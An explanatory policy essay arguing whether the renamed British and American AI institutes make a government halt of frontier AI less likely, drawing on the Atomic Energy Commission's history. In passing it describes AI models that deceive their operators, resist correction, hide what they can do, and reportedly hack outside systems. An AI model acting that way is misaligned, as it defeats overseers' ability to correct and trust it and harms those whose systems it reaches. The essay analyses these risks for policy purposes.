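If frontier AI became too dangerous to keep developing, someone would have to notice in time and a government would have to act. One fear is that the renamings make both less likely. The argument has four steps. In it, "halting" means that a government stops developers from training more capable models, at least for a while.

1. A government will halt frontier development only if an official body that it trusts says the danger is too great.
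2. A body whose job includes making its country competitive is less likely to look for such a danger, report it or get a hearing.
3. The British and American governments have given that job to their renamed institutes.
4. Therefore the chance to halt may pass before any visible disaster.

A shift toward competitiveness could make a halt less likely even if nobody suppresses a warning. Somebody has to find the danger, report it and persuade people with power, and small losses at each stage compound. As an invented example, suppose each stage has an 80% chance of success once the one before it has succeeded. A danger would then lead to a halt about 51% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). If a new interest in competitiveness cut each chance to 60%, that figure would fall to about 22%. This is why critics might care about changes that look minor one at a time.

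### Acting without official advice

Governments sometimes act on something other than official advice. In June 2026 the Trump administration made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a day after Amazon's chief executive complained about a jailbreak. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary and "not based on any formal testing process", though a Commerce official later said the government had evaluated the risks.

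But taking two products off the market is a much smaller step than halting development. Howard Lutnick reversed the removal after 18 days, and it mostly hurt one company that the administration already disliked. A halt would hurt every leading developer, and the president would have to give up some of the lead over China that he had promised to extend, so he would presumably want stronger grounds for it than a phone call.

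Warnings from the industry have not been enough to secure a slowdown. In September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supported a coordinated one, according to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026). Trump refused because he saw AI leadership as a contest with China, and he and his allies dismissed the companies' concerns as overblown or self-serving. A government laboratory would be harder to call self-serving, since it has no AI to sell. But even a trusted official warning can fail to bring about a halt. When the British institute's directors wrote to Andy Burnham in November, he took the letter seriously but did not propose one.

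These events better support the weaker claim that credible official advice makes a halt more likely, but that a government could act without such advice or ignore it. The rest of the argument holds, because fewer warnings would still make a halt less likely.

Relying on other sources of warning also has a drawback. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argues that without a standard process for evaluating models, "private, unvalidated corporate claims dictate public outcomes". In June a company's complaint led officials to act, but a company with the same access could as easily persuade them not to.

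### An agency with two jobs

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) is the best-documented American example of an agency that had to both promote and regulate an industry. In 1954 Congress asked it to encourage commercial nuclear power and ensure its safety. According to the *History* published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which replaced the AEC as regulator, the AEC tried to protect the public without "excessive requirements that would inhibit the growth of the industry". During the 1960s a growing number of critics said the AEC's rules on radiation, reactor safety and plant siting were too lax.

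The Senate Committee on Government Operations' report on the bill that broke up the AEC, *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974), cited growing criticism of a "basic conflict" between the two jobs. It called the AEC's regulatory division "weak and undernourished". In 1969 the division received $9 million, or 3.8% of the $239 million that the AEC spent on regulation and civilian reactor development combined. By the time of the report, in June 1974, the division had 1,400 of the agency's 7,439 staff and one laboratory, worth $1.7 million. The AEC's technical facilities as a whole were worth $9.7 billion.

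The committee's remedies correspond closely to the three stages at which a warning can fail:

- **Finding the danger.** The AEC's 54 safety research managers worked outside the regulatory division, and contractors did the research, mostly in the AEC's own facilities. The committee gave the new regulator its own research staff, independent of the programs that promoted nuclear power.
- **Reporting it.** Nuclear companies and their suppliers would have to report defects promptly, and the regulator would have to tell Congress and the public about every abnormal event at a licensed plant.
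- **Getting a hearing.** The AEC's commissioners had spent much of their time on developing technology. The new commissioners would only regulate, and the heads of safety, security and research would report to them directly.

The committee also rejected the original bill's simpler plan for regulation. The bill moved the development work elsewhere but would have "simply renamed" the AEC and kept the regulatory division as it was. Senators wanted to reorganize the regulatory body as well as rename it.

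According to *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025), a history by the official historians of the two successor agencies, President Gerald Ford signed the final law on 11 October 1974. The law did not put safety ahead of growth, since it also created a separate agency to develop new energy sources. The committee hoped that the country could become self-sufficient in energy as early as 1984. Supporters of nuclear power wanted the split as much as critics did.

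The AEC's record only partly supports the claim that promoting a technology weakens the search for its dangers. Regulation's share of the combined budget rose from 3.8% in 1969 to a proposed 13.4% for 1975, while one agency still handled both promotion and regulation, so outside pressure could strengthen regulation. Splitting the agency also did not prevent a serious accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where about half of a reactor's core melted in March 1979, four years after the new regulator opened.

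The comparison with the AI institutes is also imperfect. The AEC could refuse a license, which neither institute can do. Its safety work competed with a huge development budget, while the US center has about $15 million for everything. At the center, the two jobs compete more for attention and favor than for money. Critics accused the AEC of regulating reactors too weakly, not of missing a reason to give up nuclear power, so its history is weak evidence of how often an agency with two jobs would miss a reason to halt.

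### Who has the job of competing

The British institute's research agenda does not include promoting British companies. The government set up a separate unit to build up the industry, much as Congress separated the promotion of nuclear power from its regulation in 1974. The clearest exception to this separation was Jade Leung, who until September 2026 both helped lead the institute and advised the prime minister on an AI policy that included growth.

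British ministers have also kept stronger measures open, at least nominally. When the MP Liam Byrne asked about regulation, Narayan (2026) replied on 23 September that the government's "overriding priority is the safety and security of the British people". He said it was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", which does not rule out a halt, though it does not commit the government to any measure. The title of his speech three weeks later, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), also refers to both safety and security.

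Britain could halt little AI development by itself, because most of the leading developers are American. A British warning would matter mainly if it persuaded the US government.

Lutnick told the US center to oppose foreign regulation and secure American dominance of technical standards, but he kept its tests for dangerous abilities. Axios noted in May 2026 that the center was still testing, although people had expected it to move from AI safety to AI acceleration. Its staff could therefore still find a danger. They are more likely to fail at publicizing it or getting others to act on it, because the White House has restricted what they publish and Transformer points out that neither federal officials nor developers have any legal duty to listen to the center.

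Even a perfectly candid report from the center would have to convince officials who have committed themselves to winning a race for "super intelligence." The White House's official website on the subject, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, opens with the statement that the country is in such a race and intends to win it. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads the president's new Super Intelligence Force, whose members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

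The opinion piece *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (Truthdig, 2026) describes how officials might resist a halt. If American leadership in AI is a matter of national security, they can oppose any slowdown as strategically dangerous. In securitization theory's terms, they would be treating the halt as the threat. They could do this whatever the center is called, so the goal of winning matters more than the removal of "safety" from its name.

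### Delay, restriction and halt

People often speak of "stopping" a model when they mean one of three quite different powers.

| Power | What it prevents | What can continue | Use on security grounds since the renamings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delaying a release | Wide use of a finished model for a time | The developer's own use, and training of the next model | Yes, for GPT-5.6 |
| Restricting access | Use by particular people or countries | Use by approved people, and training of the next model | Yes, for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
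| Stopping training | The creation of a more capable model | Use of existing models | None by either government |

The government's power to delay a release rests more on pressure than on law. Just Security argued that Trump's order of June 2026 did not create compulsory licensing, and that he could not have done so without authority from an existing law or a new one. In practice, the pressure may have much the same effect as a licensing requirement. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the system "de facto involuntary licensing" after the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* said much the same about the unpublished framework of August. But a developer that went to court might well win, and a government that wanted a long delay would have to expect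 a challenge.

Restricting access has a firmer legal basis, though the Trump administration weakened it in May 2025, shortly before renaming the center. Harvard Law Review explains that the Commerce Department could in principle have controlled Anthropic's models by putting them on its list of restricted items. The category that would have covered model weights came from a Biden-era rule on the spread of AI, which Trump's officials had rescinded. When they wanted to restrict a model a year later, they had to interpret other rules broadly to cover it. Rescinding the Biden-era rule probably limited the government's options more than renaming the center did.

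Security reasoning has not yet led either government to stop a training run. The closest either has come is the August framework, which reportedly limits a developer's own use of a model under review. In September 2026, after a series of safety failures, Trump took the opposite course and made a one-page accord with six companies, which he called "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. The accord calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight, but the companies would arrange these themselves.

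Security arguments are also made against powers milder than a halt. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that limits on releases and exports could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies develop and sell competing models. That concern would apply much more strongly to a halt than to a delay of a few weeks.

### Keeping a dangerous model or not building it

A government that fears misuse has reason to treat a powerful model like a weapon that is harmful in an enemy's hands but useful in its own. It will want to protect the model's weights, keep its abilities secret and let trusted people use it for defense. Anthropic followed this logic when it limited the release of Mythos. The better a model is at hacking, the more a government will want its own side to have it first, so fear of misuse can be a reason to build the next model faster.

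Loss of control is different because restricting a model to trusted users doesn't prevent it. A model that deceives its operators or resists correction could do so even in a guarded government building. Limiting access would reduce the number of systems the model could reach, but secrecy would also leave fewer outsiders to notice a problem. Meanwhile, the developer might be using the model to build its successor. If nobody knows how to control a system of a certain capability, the only sure protection is to hold off building it until somebody does.

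If the danger is what an enemy might do with AI, being ahead in the race is protection, and an agreement to stop looks like giving up an advantage. But if nobody can control the system, whoever wins the race may be the first to be harmed. Rival governments that believed this would both gain from a halt, provided each could check that the other had stopped.

The risk of misuse can also be a reason not to build a model, if its developer cannot protect the weights from theft or plans to let anyone download them. Fear of losing control does not rule out all development, since researchers need capable models to learn how to control them. A government might also believe that a careless rival will build the system anyway and decide that it is safer to build it first.

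The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) faced two similar dangers. A reactor accident resembles loss of control, and the theft of plutonium for a bomb resembles misuse. An internal AEC study found protection against theft "entirely inadequate", partly because reactor safety had received more attention. The Senate Committee on Government Operations responded by putting the two subjects under directors of equal rank. The US center may instead be neglecting loss of control. Lutnick's examples of risks to study left out "system autonomy", and the June 2026 order covered only hacking. The British institute studies both misuse and loss of control, so an emphasis on security doesn't have to exclude either.

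### What the institutes could have lost

Defenders of the renamings have a strong argument that the governments took away no power to halt AI development, because the institutes never had the power to halt anything. They can also argue that security concerns lead to more government action. When the US center tested o1 under its old name, its formal role ended with a report. Under a president who opposed regulation, national security concerns led to a system for reviewing models and the withdrawal of two of them. The Brennan Center (2026) read the June order as an attempt to reconcile Trump's dislike of regulation with the recognition that he could not ignore AI's serious risks to national security.

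The reply is that a security body may find and report fewer dangers but be more likely to persuade someone to act on them. Suppose the old institute had an 80% chance of finding a danger, an 80% chance of reporting it, and a 20% chance of persuading anyone to act. It would succeed at all three stages 13% of the time. A security body with a 60% chance at each stage would succeed 22% of the time. With these numbers, which are also invented, the change makes a halt more likely.

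The reply is right about formal power but less convincing about what was lost, because an adviser without power is useful only for its warnings. If the center stops looking for signs that AI is escaping control, or can report them only in private to people committed to winning the AI race, the public and Congress lose a possible reason to demand a halt.

The improved hearing also has to extend to loss of control. In 2026 American officials restricted Anthropic's models because they feared foreign misuse, but they left loss of control to the industry. The center also gained little influence from its new name, since established security agencies got the main jobs in the new review system. This is evidence that the government listens to security agencies about misuse, but it does not show that the government would listen to the center about loss of control.

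The reply has better support in Britain, where the AI Security Institute warned about loss of control and a prime minister read parts of the warning to Parliament. But nobody knows whether he would have listened less if it had still been called the AI Safety Institute.

### Open disagreements

It is unclear whether American security officials would ever consider loss of control over AI a serious enough threat to justify halting AI development in the US. They have some reason to, since a military that cannot rely on its own AI is weaker, and Trump has told the armed forces to use controllable systems. But they might instead conclude that the need for better control is a reason to fund more research and keep building.

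People also disagree about how to make official advice more trustworthy. Rasser wants Congress to create an AI security review agency with emergency powers, adequate resources and safeguards against capture. Industry could still capture the agency, or whoever held power could use it for political ends, but Rasser argues that both dangers are greater under the present informal system. The history of the AEC suggests that if Congress limited the agency's work to security, it would need to name loss of control explicitly. Otherwise, the agency could begin with the same gap as the June order.

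The hardest disagreement is about timing. Charlie Bullock of LawAI told Transformer that interest in strengthening the center might suddenly grow when "some scary thing happens, or somebody gets spooked, or some people get hurt". On this view, there will still be a chance to act because alarming incidents will come before a catastrophe. Garekar was less hopeful and thought major safety laws or global cooperation were unlikely before serious incidents. Some had already happened by then. According to Basu, on the day Trump presented his accord, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

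Those incidents led to bills in Congress but not to a halt. Either they were not serious enough to justify one, or governments will not act until they see far more damage. People who hold the second view have more reason to worry about the institutes, because a model that hides what it can do might not cause a smaller disaster that would prompt governments to act before a larger one.
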